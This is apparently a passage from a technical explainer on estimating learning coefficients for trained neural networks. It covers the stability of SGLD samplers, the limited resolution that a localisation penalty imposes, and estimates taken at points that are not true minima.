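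No exact value is known for a trained language model, so estimates can't be tuned against one. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated coefficients for individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, in a four-layer model. They could compare sampling methods only by how stable the estimates were. A variant of SGLD based on RMSProp, an adaptive training method, gave consistent curves over training and failed visibly when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning. Researchers have used such estimates on language models with up to 100 million parameters and found that changes in the estimates coincide with changes in the model's behaviour during training. This use relies on comparisons within one model, which are less sensitive to a constant error.

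The sampler also has limited resolution. To keep the samples near θ_0, researchers usually add a penalty ½γ‖θ − θ_0‖². For a quadratic loss, a direction with Hessian eigenvalue h then contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate, instead of ½. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01 for small transformers, after trying a range of settings. With these values, a direction with h = 0.00033 contributes only ¼, and one with much smaller h contributes almost nothing. A low estimate therefore cannot distinguish exactly flat directions from slightly curved ones. Even an exact value below p/2 would not show whether the minimum is isolated, since the degenerate minimum of x⁴ is.

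The definition also assumes that θ_0 is a local minimum, which training rarely reaches exactly. If the sampler finds enough nearby points with lower loss, the estimate can be negative, which proves that θ_0 is not a minimum. A positive estimate is inconclusive. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of nearby weights whose outputs stay close to those of the trained network. This can be done far from any minimum and needs only a few samples, but it does not locate a critical point.
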